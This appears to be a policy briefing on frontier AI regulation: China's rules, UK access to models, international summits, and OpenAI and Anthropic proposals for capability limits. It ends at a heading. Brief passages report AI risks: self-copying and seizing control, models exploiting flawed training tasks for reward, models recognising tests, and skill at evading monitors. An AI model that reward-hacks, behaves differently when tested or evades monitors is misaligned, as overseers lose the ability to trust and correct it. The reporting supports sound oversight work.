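China has no general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, included one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it in 2025. Instead, regulators have written separate rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, each building on the last.

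China's most important rules for frontier models are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

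Filing a new chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) works as approval, because the company cannot lawfully launch the service until the filing process is complete. The company tests its model and sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, which may run its own tests before passing the case to the national regulator. The CAC said that 302 generative AI services had completed the process by the end of 2024.

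A technical document from February 2024, available in English from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sets out the tests. The company must have a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a random sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a second bank of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set of harmless questions, so that developers cannot pass with a model that refuses everything. Much of this became a national standard in November 2025.

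Western standards bodies have struggled to write numerical pass marks like these for frontier AI. China can set them because it is testing for risks that are easier to measure. The first group of risks is content that offends "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system, and others include discrimination and breaches of privacy. A model could pass every question and still be able to break out of a test environment.

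China also has the most detailed labelling rules of the three. Since September 2025, companies have had to give AI-generated text, images, audio and video both a noticeable label and a hidden one in the file's data. Online platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users when content is, or may be, AI-generated. These rules help against fraud and fake news but do not limit what a model can do.

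Chinese officials take the more extreme risks seriously on paper. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, warns that AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to "seize control from humans". A second version a year later said more about loss of control, the spread of weapons knowledge, and the risks of open models. The framework recommends precautions to developers and users, but as guidance, with no penalties.

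China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. Under it, the state will support AI research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical rules, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. This gives regulators a statutory basis for later rules on frontier risk, but the law itself does not specify which abilities would be too dangerous or require developers to test for them.

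Chinese companies have also made voluntary promises. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to test their models for weaknesses, keep the models secure and be more open about what the models can do. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found that these promises had much in common with those made at the Seoul summit.

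The approval system has a gap that matters to other countries, because the Interim Measures do not clearly apply when a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights for people abroad to download. The Measures exempt research and services that are not offered to the public in China. When Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July, China's rules on public chatbots gave it no assurance about the model's safety.

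### The three systems compared

| Law or system | Who is covered | What a developer must show before release | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models on the EU market trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and others that the Commission designates | Evaluations, risk reduction and documentation, but it needs no approval | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |
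| California's SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | A public report, and for large developers a safety framework and risk assessments | Nobody under this law |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same thresholds as California | Much the same as California, plus registration for large developers | Nobody under this law |
| US federal system | Developers that volunteer | Nothing compulsory; they can offer up to 30 days' access | No general power, but the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 |
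| FRONTIER Act, not yet passed | Models above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers | A public report, and for larger developers a framework and outside checks | The Secretary of Commerce, if there is an imminent catastrophic risk |
| China's Interim Measures | Public services in mainland China that could influence opinion | A security assessment and test results, mostly about content | The CAC, by withholding approval or ordering a suspension |

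China has the strictest control before release and the EU has the broadest legal duties, but neither's rules clearly cover a model kept inside the company that developed it. OpenAI's prototype would have needed no approval in China, and OpenAI can argue that it was exempt in the EU. California and New York require large developers to report on the risks of internal use, but neither state can order them to stop that use. Of the measures in the table, only the FRONTIER Act, which Congress has not passed, would expressly let a government halt internal use.

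## Would binding UK rules cost the country access to the best models?

Ministers' main objection to a law like the EU's or California's is that Britain might lose access to the models it wants to make safe. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, made this case most fully on 6 December 2026, a day after the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, called for independent testing.

### What MI6 asked for and how Reynolds replied

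MI6 chief Blaise Metreweli told the Doha Forum that developers should let others test their products before release, as happens in aviation and medicine, according to *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril* (2026). Her call for testing included open-weight models, IBTimes UK's *AI Could Pose 'Catastrophic Risks' to Global Security, MI6 Chief Warns* (2026) reported. Constantin (2026) quotes her as saying "Released models cannot be recalled" in *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*.

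Metreweli appealed to the companies and did not ask for a law. She expected regulation to lag behind the technology and said containing the threats "requires us not to wait to be compelled", according to LBC's *MI6 tracking ‘potentially catastrophic risks’ linked to AI*. The next day the BBC asked Reynolds whether Parliament could compel developers to accept independent testing.

Reynolds feared that Britain would take "a legal step" and lose access to frontier models, which he thought would be counterproductive while the United States and China were competing for power. He also said that having rules but "no one to regulate" was as bad as having all the companies and no rules, Nation.Cymru reported. In September he had argued that Britain needs access to foreign models partly to regulate well, according to LBC's *The UK 'needs access' to US and Chinese AI models*. If he is right, a badly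 judged safety law could leave officials knowing less about the dangers.

Cyber defence strengthens his case. A criminal abroad can use a new model to attack a British hospital even if the developer doesn't sell it in Britain. If British law kept the model out, the hospital's security staff would have to manage without it. Smith gives an example from October, when somebody used OpenAI's tools to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70% of websites use.

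But the danger is as great as Reynolds suggests only if developers or the US government would respond to a British law by withholding models, and would do so for long enough to cause more harm than the law prevented.

### What the release data show

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research group Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), provides the best evidence on the first point. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Researchers checked whether each model reached the EU and UK later than the United States, or never, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason. Companies delayed or withheld 7% of the releases in the UK and 11% in the EU.

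Those rates amount to about 26 releases in the UK and 41 in the EU. The total is close to the 68 cases whose causes GovAI examined, so a model that was late in both markets apparently counts as two cases. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the cases mainly to regulation. Nine seemed to have another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing languages or an unfinished product.

Data protection law caused most of the regulatory delays, especially where developers had trained models on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video had more trouble than text-only models. The UK and EU have similar data protection laws, but EU regulators enforced theirs more aggressively and took longer to explain how they applied to language models. How regulators apply a law can therefore matter as much as its wording.

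The study cannot fully separate the effects of regulation from those of commercial choice. Companies seldom publish the advice behind a launch date, and blaming a regulator is easier than admitting that a product was not ready or that a smaller market could wait. In November 2024 the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) linked a delay by OpenAI to the EU's AI Act, nine months before the Act's duties on general-purpose models were due to apply. OpenAI may have been preparing early, but the case shows that a delay can be only loosely connected to the law blamed for it.

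The headline rates also combine short delays with models that never arrived, and they are raised by Meta, which delayed or withheld about 15% of its releases in the UK and 26% in the EU, more than any other company in the study. The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, though European developers could build applications on the model as soon as Americans could.

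Delays have also become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in either market. Smith cites the 7% figure as evidence that regulation "is already delaying" British access, but the figure is an average over eight years, so it is weak evidence about 2026.

The same five months are a useful test of a binding frontier law because the AI Act's duties already applied. GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed any release. But the data end before the Commission could enforce those duties, and the researchers warned that enforcement might create new barriers (Figueiredo, 2026, *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*).

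Reynolds was also asked about a different kind of rule, one that would make American companies hand unreleased models to British testers. Data protection law governs how companies use people's information. The study can show that developers usually tolerate European regulation, but not that they would tolerate a requirement to hand over unreleased models. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, said policymakers should consider delays when designing AI rules, according to *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026).

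### Delay, compliance and half-compliance

Fortune (2025) reported in January that Sora, OpenAI's video generator, was still unavailable in the UK and EU, one of a growing list of late launches that included Google's Gemini and Meta's AI assistant. OpenAI released Sora in both markets the following month, and most of the other well-known delayed products also launched eventually.

| Product | Where it was unavailable | What happened next |
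|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Italy, from the end of March 2023, after an order from the privacy regulator | Returned after about four weeks with new privacy notices and controls |
| Bard (Google) | The EU, when it opened to British and American users in March 2023 | Arrived in July 2023 |
| Claude 3 Opus, web version (Anthropic) | The EU, from March 2024 | Arrived after 71 days |
| Sora (OpenAI) | The UK and EU, from December 2024 | Arrived at the end of February 2025 |
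| Llama 3.2 models that read images (Meta) | The EU, from September 2024 | Meta's licence excluded people and companies based there |

The Llama case shows that a company will sometimes withhold a product from a large market. Meta was giving those models away, so it had less to lose by withholding them than a company that charges for access.

Developers have also changed their practices to satisfy a British regulator. In October 2026 the ICO announced that ten of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's DeepSeek, had made or promised data protection improvements under its supervision. The companies agreed to explain their use of data more clearly, make it easier for people to exercise their rights, and assess their safeguards more rigorously. Britain therefore has developers to regulate, even though most of these companies do their research abroad.

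The ICO was accommodating too. It acknowledged that current training methods are technically difficult to reconcile with British data protection law, and it is discussing the problem with the government. A stricter regulator might have got less cooperation. But the ICO has also raised awkward subjects, questioning OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI about their recent testing and use of AI agents.

A company can also stay in a market and comply badly. When enforcement of the AI Act began in August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin assessed 39 of the required summaries of training data and found 20 still missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). Most developers that had used Common Crawl, a vast collection of web pages, did not specify which version, so outsiders could not tell which pages the models had learned from. Developers might well respond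 to a British law in the same way, in which case the UK would keep access to their models but ministers would have trouble enforcing the rules.

### How much a delay would hurt

The harm from delayed access depends on who has to wait. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes between access for governments, for independent evaluators, and for the researchers and companies that defend computer systems. Reynolds doesn't separate these from access for ordinary customers. An accountancy firm can wait ten weeks for a better chatbot without much harm, but the same delay could matter a great deal to the people protecting a bank.

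AISI's four-month doubling time for hacking tasks allows a rough estimate. If progress were smooth, the longest task an attacker's new model could complete would exceed the longest that a defender's older model could complete by this ratio:

ratio = 2^(delay in months ÷ 4)

A 30-day delay gives a ratio of about 1.2, and the 71-day delay for Claude 3 Opus gives about 1.5. A one-year delay would give 8. Real progress comes in jumps, so a short delay could matter much more if it followed a big jump. But British defenders could use a rival developer's model or an open-weight one in the meantime. A delay of a few weeks would therefore be manageable, but losing the leading models for a year would be a serious handicap.

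The newest model is also only part of a good defence, because people still have to install fixes for the flaws it finds. Richard Horne, who heads the National Cyber Security Centre, told the BBC that Britain had relied on cheap technology and failed to keep it up to date.

A law could shorten the wait for defenders by letting the security services and approved hospitals, banks and power companies use a model while AISI finished testing it. Developers already release some powerful models to selected organisations first. GovAI's examples include Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 Cyber.

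### Washington can withhold models anyway

Britain had no frontier AI law when it lost access to American models in June 2026. The US order that forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 also covered Mythos 5, and applied even to the company's foreign employees. Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to respond (Key, 2026, *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*). Disruption was small because Fable had been available for only a few days.

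Anthropic could cut off every customer at once because it runs the models itself and sends users only the answers, as Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) explained. The order applied equally to the EU, which had a binding law, and Britain, which did not. In September, the White House asked developers to delay giving AISI their new models, even though Britain's approach was voluntary. GovAI concluded that American security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

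These episodes also show how easily Washington, which has opposed even American states' AI laws, could retaliate against a British one. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reported that the October reversal followed lobbying by Narayan. The White House might have been less receptive if Parliament had just imposed legal duties on American companies. Nobody can calculate this risk from past release dates, and it is a better reason for caution than the fear that developers would choose to leave.

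Even if the UK avoided legislation, it would still depend on American models. Key compares this dependence to Trident, Britain's nuclear weapons system, which relies on American technical support. She warns that British companies building products on American models could fall behind their American rivals if cut-offs became frequent. Public services that relied on the models could also stop working properly without notice.

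Ministers accept that this is a problem. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, argued that Britain needed more control and leverage over AI (Caithness Business, *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, 2026). Reynolds likewise wants "sovereign capability", with British firms involved in AI. That may help in the long run, but it will not give Britain its own frontier model in time for the next dispute. LBC's *UK 'cannot put the brakes on AI' using domestic legislation* reported that Reynolds did not rule out countries one day agreeing to pause development.

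### What Britain could require without losing much

Britain has some bargaining power. OpenAI chose the UK in April 2026 for its first permanent base outside the United States, and Anthropic announced an expansion there with room for 800 employees. Both would presumably be reluctant to abandon British customers. But the British economy is only about a fifth the size of the EU's, so a developer might accept burdensome rules to stay in the EU market that it would refuse for Britain alone.

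Companies also benefit from the AI Security Institute's expertise. The institute says developers keep working with it because its evaluations are "rigorous, reproducible and grounded in real‑world risk", though it has an interest in saying so. A legal duty to accept much the same tests would add little work for a company that already cooperates.

Paperwork would be the easiest thing for Britain to require, because large developers already write safety frameworks for California and incident reports for the EU. If Britain accepted the same documents on the same deadlines, a company would save very little by leaving. In July, the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed a regulator that could compel access for testing and set conditions for a model's release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Matching other countries' rules would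 help less with such a regulator, because its powers would go beyond anything in Californian law.

If the UK required testing only before a model's release in Britain, developers could obey both the British and US governments, because the US government could finish its own review first. British customers might then get the model a few weeks after Americans.

A power to block a model altogether would pose the greatest risk to access and give the least protection against some dangers. Metreweli said in Doha that "a model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere" (quoted in CBS News, *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*). A British ban could still stop a hospital from relying on an unreliable model.

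Ministers have already accepted some risk of upsetting developers. Smith used the access argument against the AI clause in the CSR Bill, but the government went ahead with the clause.

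## What have international agreements achieved, and what is now proposed?

Ministers who doubt that one country can regulate frontier AI want an international agreement. Governments have been signing statements on the subject since 2023, but almost none are binding. The main exception, a European treaty, barely covers what developers do before they release a model.

### The summits, from Bletchley to Delhi

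On 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the EU agreed the Bletchley Declaration at Rishi Sunak's summit in Bletchley Park. They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories included China, whose vice-minister Wu Zhaohui attended alongside American and European leaders. BusinessLIVE's *US, China and scores of governments sign AI safety ‘Bletchley Declaration’* (2023) called this a first for Western efforts to manage AI safety.

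The Bletchley Declaration had some value because the United States and China both endorsed its description of the danger. But it only encouraged developers to be open about how they would measure and limit dangerous abilities, and a government could do nothing without breaching it. Tech Monitor's *Governments agree Bletchley Declaration on AI safety at UK summit* doubted that close cooperation would follow, because the signatories regulated AI so differently and the United States was restricting China's supply of advanced chips, both of which are still true.

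The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced safety commitments from companies, announced in FE News' *Historic first as companies across the globe agree safety commitments*, and an agreement to link national safety institutes, covered in TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU also agreed to work on thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, in time for the next summit. China took part but did not sign, and the next summit ended without shared thresholds.

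France hosted that summit in Paris in February 2025 and widened it to cover jobs, energy and public services. About 60 countries, including China, signed a closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the UK and the US refused. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes the refusal as part of a sharp turn away from AI safety and towards the new American administration's priorities.

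The government's complaint was fair, since the statement was not binding and contained little about dangerous models. But refusing to sign had a disadvantage. The UK, which had started the summits at Bletchley fifteen months earlier, had joined the United States in rejecting an agreement that China had signed.

India held the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries endorsed its declaration, and this time the UK, the US and China all did so. The declaration focused on spreading the benefits of AI, and its commitments were voluntary.

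The summits' most useful product is probably the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the scientific evidence led by Yoshua Bengio. The countries at Bletchley agreed to support it, according to Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Bengio's team published two shorter updates in the autumn of 2025 because AI was changing too quickly for a yearly report.

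AISI provides part of the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*. The report's second update (2025) lists scientists from Berkeley, Stanford and Tsinghua University in Beijing among its contributors, so negotiators can start from a description of the risks that experts in both the United States and China helped to write. The report makes no policy recommendations, and the US government backed the first edition but not the second.

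### A European treaty and two UN bodies

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, wrote the first binding international treaty on AI. The UK, the US and the EU signed the treaty, called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, when it opened for signature in September 2024. A country that ratifies the convention (formally agrees to be bound by it) must ensure that its public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must also provide for risk assessments and give people a way to challenge harmful decisions.

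The convention is much looser on private companies. Each country can apply the rules to them directly or find other ways to meet the convention's aims. The convention also exempts national security, and it exempts research on systems not yet in use unless testing them could interfere with human rights. A developer's internal tests would therefore mostly fall outside it. The convention has no court and no fines, so member countries mainly supervise one another through reports and meetings.

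In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies that include far more countries. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who are to publish a yearly summary of the evidence without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments and other interested groups, and the Assembly scheduled its first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body deals with military AI.

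The Assembly created both bodies without a vote, but the United States later hardened its position. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. A UN body gives a say to countries that have no frontier developers and were not invited to Bletchley, but it can do little about the developers if the country where most of them are based rejects it.

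### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham wants to use the G20, a group of large economies that includes both the United States and China. He told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that Britain would work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" during its presidency in 2027, according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. On 30 November he named the proposed agreement the Manchester Compact and set out four "guardrails", which the Prime Minister's Office published:

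| Guardrail | What it would mean | How easily anyone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in | Hard, because no existing test can guarantee it for much more capable models |
| Openness | Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly | Fairly easy after an incident becomes known |
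| Independent checks | Outside experts can examine whether developers are managing the risks | Easy, if the agreement defines what access they get |
| Public benefit | AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Hard, because it covers so much |

Openness and independent checks are the most promising guardrails, because the EU, California and New York have already put versions of them into law. The guardrail on human control matters more, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that control, as AISI's letter had just warned Burnham. The guardrails also set no limit on capability. As published, they would let a government approve any model it considered controllable.

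AISI is to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 summit in Miami, which the United States is due to host in mid-December. That gave it only about two weeks from Burnham's announcement. Negotiations would then run through 2027 and finish at the leaders' summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham accepts that the world cannot wait until then to act, according to Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*.

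The Commons business committee wants ministers to publish their aims for the presidency within three months, by February 2027, along with their negotiating priorities, the ministers responsible and the milestones. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the subjects the committee has in mind are access to models, safety assessments, incident reporting and high-risk releases. The committee also wants an assessment of the options for a treaty. This would be useful because Burnham's announcement left open whether the Compact would be legally binding, and negotiators can't sensibly draft the text until they know.

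Burnham models the Compact on the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis. ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reports his argument that small working groups agreed principles for each country to implement. That method changed how banks operated, largely because national regulators turned the principles into binding rules. Britain has no such regulator for frontier AI. For the Compact to succeed in the same way, Parliament would have to pass the sort of law that ministers have put off since 2024.

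The G20's own record on AI is less encouraging. At Osaka in 2019, its leaders endorsed AI principles that included fairness, transparency, safety and accountability. The G20 Research Group (2024) notes that they are non-binding, and the Bennett School (2025) traces them to earlier OECD principles. Later presidencies added worker protection and the environment to the topics covered, but produced no agreement on what developers must do.

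Burnham also called Britain an "honest broker" in the speech where he announced an AI partnership with the United States to protect critical infrastructure. The partnership may help AISI keep its access to American models, but it may also make Chinese officials wonder how neutral Britain would be in a dispute between Washington and Beijing.

### OpenAI's proposal for a limit

On the day that Burnham announced his guardrails, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The Compact has no such limits. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued that people might be unable to control an AI system vastly beyond their understanding, even if it tried to do exactly what they wanted. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could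 rise as safety methods improved.

They suggested perplexity as the main yardstick, alongside other evaluations. A language model is trained to predict the next token, and at every step it gives each possible token a probability. Perplexity measures how well it predicted the tokens that actually came next. If the model gave those tokens probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

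perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose the model gave the next three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their negative logarithms are about 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. The average is 1.39, so the perplexity is 4. The model did as well as if it had narrowed every choice down to four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave all three tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

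Developers also call log-perplexity "pretraining loss", because they use it to measure progress in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. The idea of using it as a limit came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published the company's own figures on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*:

| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Perplexity, using natural logarithms | What Pachocki associates with it |
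|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| The next stage | 0.68–0.70 | About 2.0 | Unknown |

Pachocki argues that benchmarks go out of date as models master them, while this figure has stayed informative for years. The figure also doesn't depend on whether people or AI systems did the research behind a model, which matters because he thinks AI could produce a rapid surge of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He wants developers to agree not to cross a first limit until they can monitor models better. One possible condition for crossing it is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

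The figures also show that the limit would be hard to choose. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which score. A ceiling of 0.70 would be precise, but setting it would mean guessing what a model scoring 0.69 could do.

OpenAI measured these scores on its own internal code, so no outsider can repeat the test. A public set of texts would let outsiders repeat it, but a developer could distort the result by training its model on those texts. Companies also divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, which makes their scores hard to compare. Microsoft's AI chief raised the same difficulty, and Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score does not prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

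OpenAI has not proposed a first limit or a date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that the plan leaves open how anyone would measure the safety milestone or verify that a developer had reached it. Altman called the plan "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). As an example of why it wants shared rules, OpenAI cited its decision in September to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, without knowing whether its rivals were following comparable standards.

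### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures, but he thought loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

It misses the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as programming and receives rewards for good results. This stage can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss at all. Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models:

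| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A ceiling of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

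Kaplan's second objection is that developers could cheat by adjusting a model's training so that its loss looked worse without making the model weaker. Avoiding the limit this way would take almost no effort or expense, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese report. Unlike most tests, a limit would reward poor scores, which a developer can always produce deliberately.

He also fears that the limit would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. If a practice task is flawed, a model may learn to exploit the flaw for reward, and Anthropic has evidence that flawed tasks contributed to some recent incidents. In its tests, models with larger pretraining also misbehaved less. The average misalignment score fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, its smallest current model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan warned that this comparison is complicated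 because the models are getting better at recognising tests.

The first objection is the most serious, but it applies to using loss as the only measure, which OpenAI did not propose. Pachocki had himself listed as a weakness that loss does not count progress outside pretraining. The two companies' positions are closer than the exchange suggests. Kaplan would add direct measures of a finished model's overall ability, its skill at evading monitors and how much it speeds up AI research.

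Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fell below the American threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, some far below. A treaty that copied that threshold might therefore miss many of the models it was meant to cover.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would also limit the speed of AI development. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for legislation with "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Anthropic has begun with 14 days, exempting work on safety and security. A waiting period is easier to define than a level of intelligence, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company has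 kept its promise unless somebody is inside to check.

### New institutions and China's alternative

Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, has favoured permanent international bodies. In early 2025 he suggested a joint research centre for the final steps towards human-level AI, modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. He would pair it with an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. A wider body of governments would decide how the technology should be used.

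An inspectorate would need tests that every government accepted, and those could come well before a new CERN. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, called in November 2026 for more international cooperation on testing new models, according to Cyprus Mail. Common testing would save developers from repeating similar evaluations in each country and give countries without an institute like AISI some evidence of their own, but it would not settle who could stop a model that failed.

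China's President Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Chinese proposals put the UN at the centre and emphasise helping poorer countries to build and use AI. Wu had likewise insisted at Bletchley that all countries, whatever their size, have equal rights to develop and use the technology.

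This appeals to governments that fear rules written by the countries in the lead. It also suits China, which is trying to catch up and has an interest in resisting limits that would preserve the American advantage. When Amodei first proposed pacing, the state newspaper China Daily called it a "self-serving bid for profit". Kendra Schaefer, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, argued in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

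Open-weight models are likely to make agreement particularly difficult. About 70% of the modified models on Hugging Face now derive from Chinese ones, and Schaefer describes open release as a geopolitical position for China. An agreement to restrict open release would harm Chinese developers much more than Anthropic or OpenAI, which mostly keep their best models' weights private.

### Treaties to control or ban superintelligence

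Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, called in September 2026 for a new treaty on the "regulated and safe development of superintelligence". He wrote to Burnham and the heads of the UN and the OECD after an Anthropic researcher warned of catastrophe. He wanted to put safety first without banning innovation, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Gaydio reported that he asked Burnham to put the treaty on the G7 and G20 agendas. A Cabinet Office spokesperson responded by praising AISI's funding and work with industry.

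Other campaigners want specific prohibitions. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, called on governments to agree "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. The next month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and strong public support for doing so.

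The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anybody builds it with current methods, has drafted a treaty that shows what a ban might involve. The November 2025 draft would forbid training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of training above 10²². Training Meta's Llama 3.1 took about 38 times the proposed maximum. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

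The draft sets its limit that low because training methods improve, and a limit just above today's models might soon allow much more dangerous ones. The economic loss is worth bearing if the draft is right about the danger. Otherwise, the world would needlessly give up years of medical and scientific progress and build a very intrusive inspection system. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

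### What a binding deal would need

A state that slows down alone may lose its lead without making the world much safer. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, an explainer based on academic work, starts from this problem. A simple game shows why. The numbers below are invented, and each is the value to one state of what it and its rival do:

| | The rival slows | The rival races |
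|---|---|---|
| This state slows | 4 | 0 |
| This state races | 3 | 2 |

Both states do best if both slow down. Suppose each state's payoff is 4 if both slow, 3 if it races while its rival slows, 2 if both race, and 0 if it slows alone. A state that thinks its rival will slow with probability p can then expect 4p from slowing and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing, so slowing is the better choice only if p is more than two-thirds. Verification helps by making each side more confident that the other will slow.

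Now suppose that racing while the rival slows is worth 5 instead of 3, because the winner would gain lasting military superiority. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, so confidence that the rival will slow is no longer enough reason to slow. The agreement would also need a penalty large enough to cancel the gain from cheating. Much of the disagreement about treaties is about which of these games the United States and China are playing.

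#### A limit that both sides can measure

Limits on computing power are the easiest to check, but computing power is a poor guide to danger. Limits on ability track danger more closely but depend on tests that are hard to standardise. Limits on perplexity fall between the two, because perplexity is more informative about a model than computing power is but does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning.

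A workable agreement would probably use computing power to decide which projects to inspect, and capability tests to decide what those projects may do next. Negotiators would also have to revise both regularly, because a limit on AI could be out of date in a year, whereas arms treaties often keep much the same limits for decades.

#### Verification

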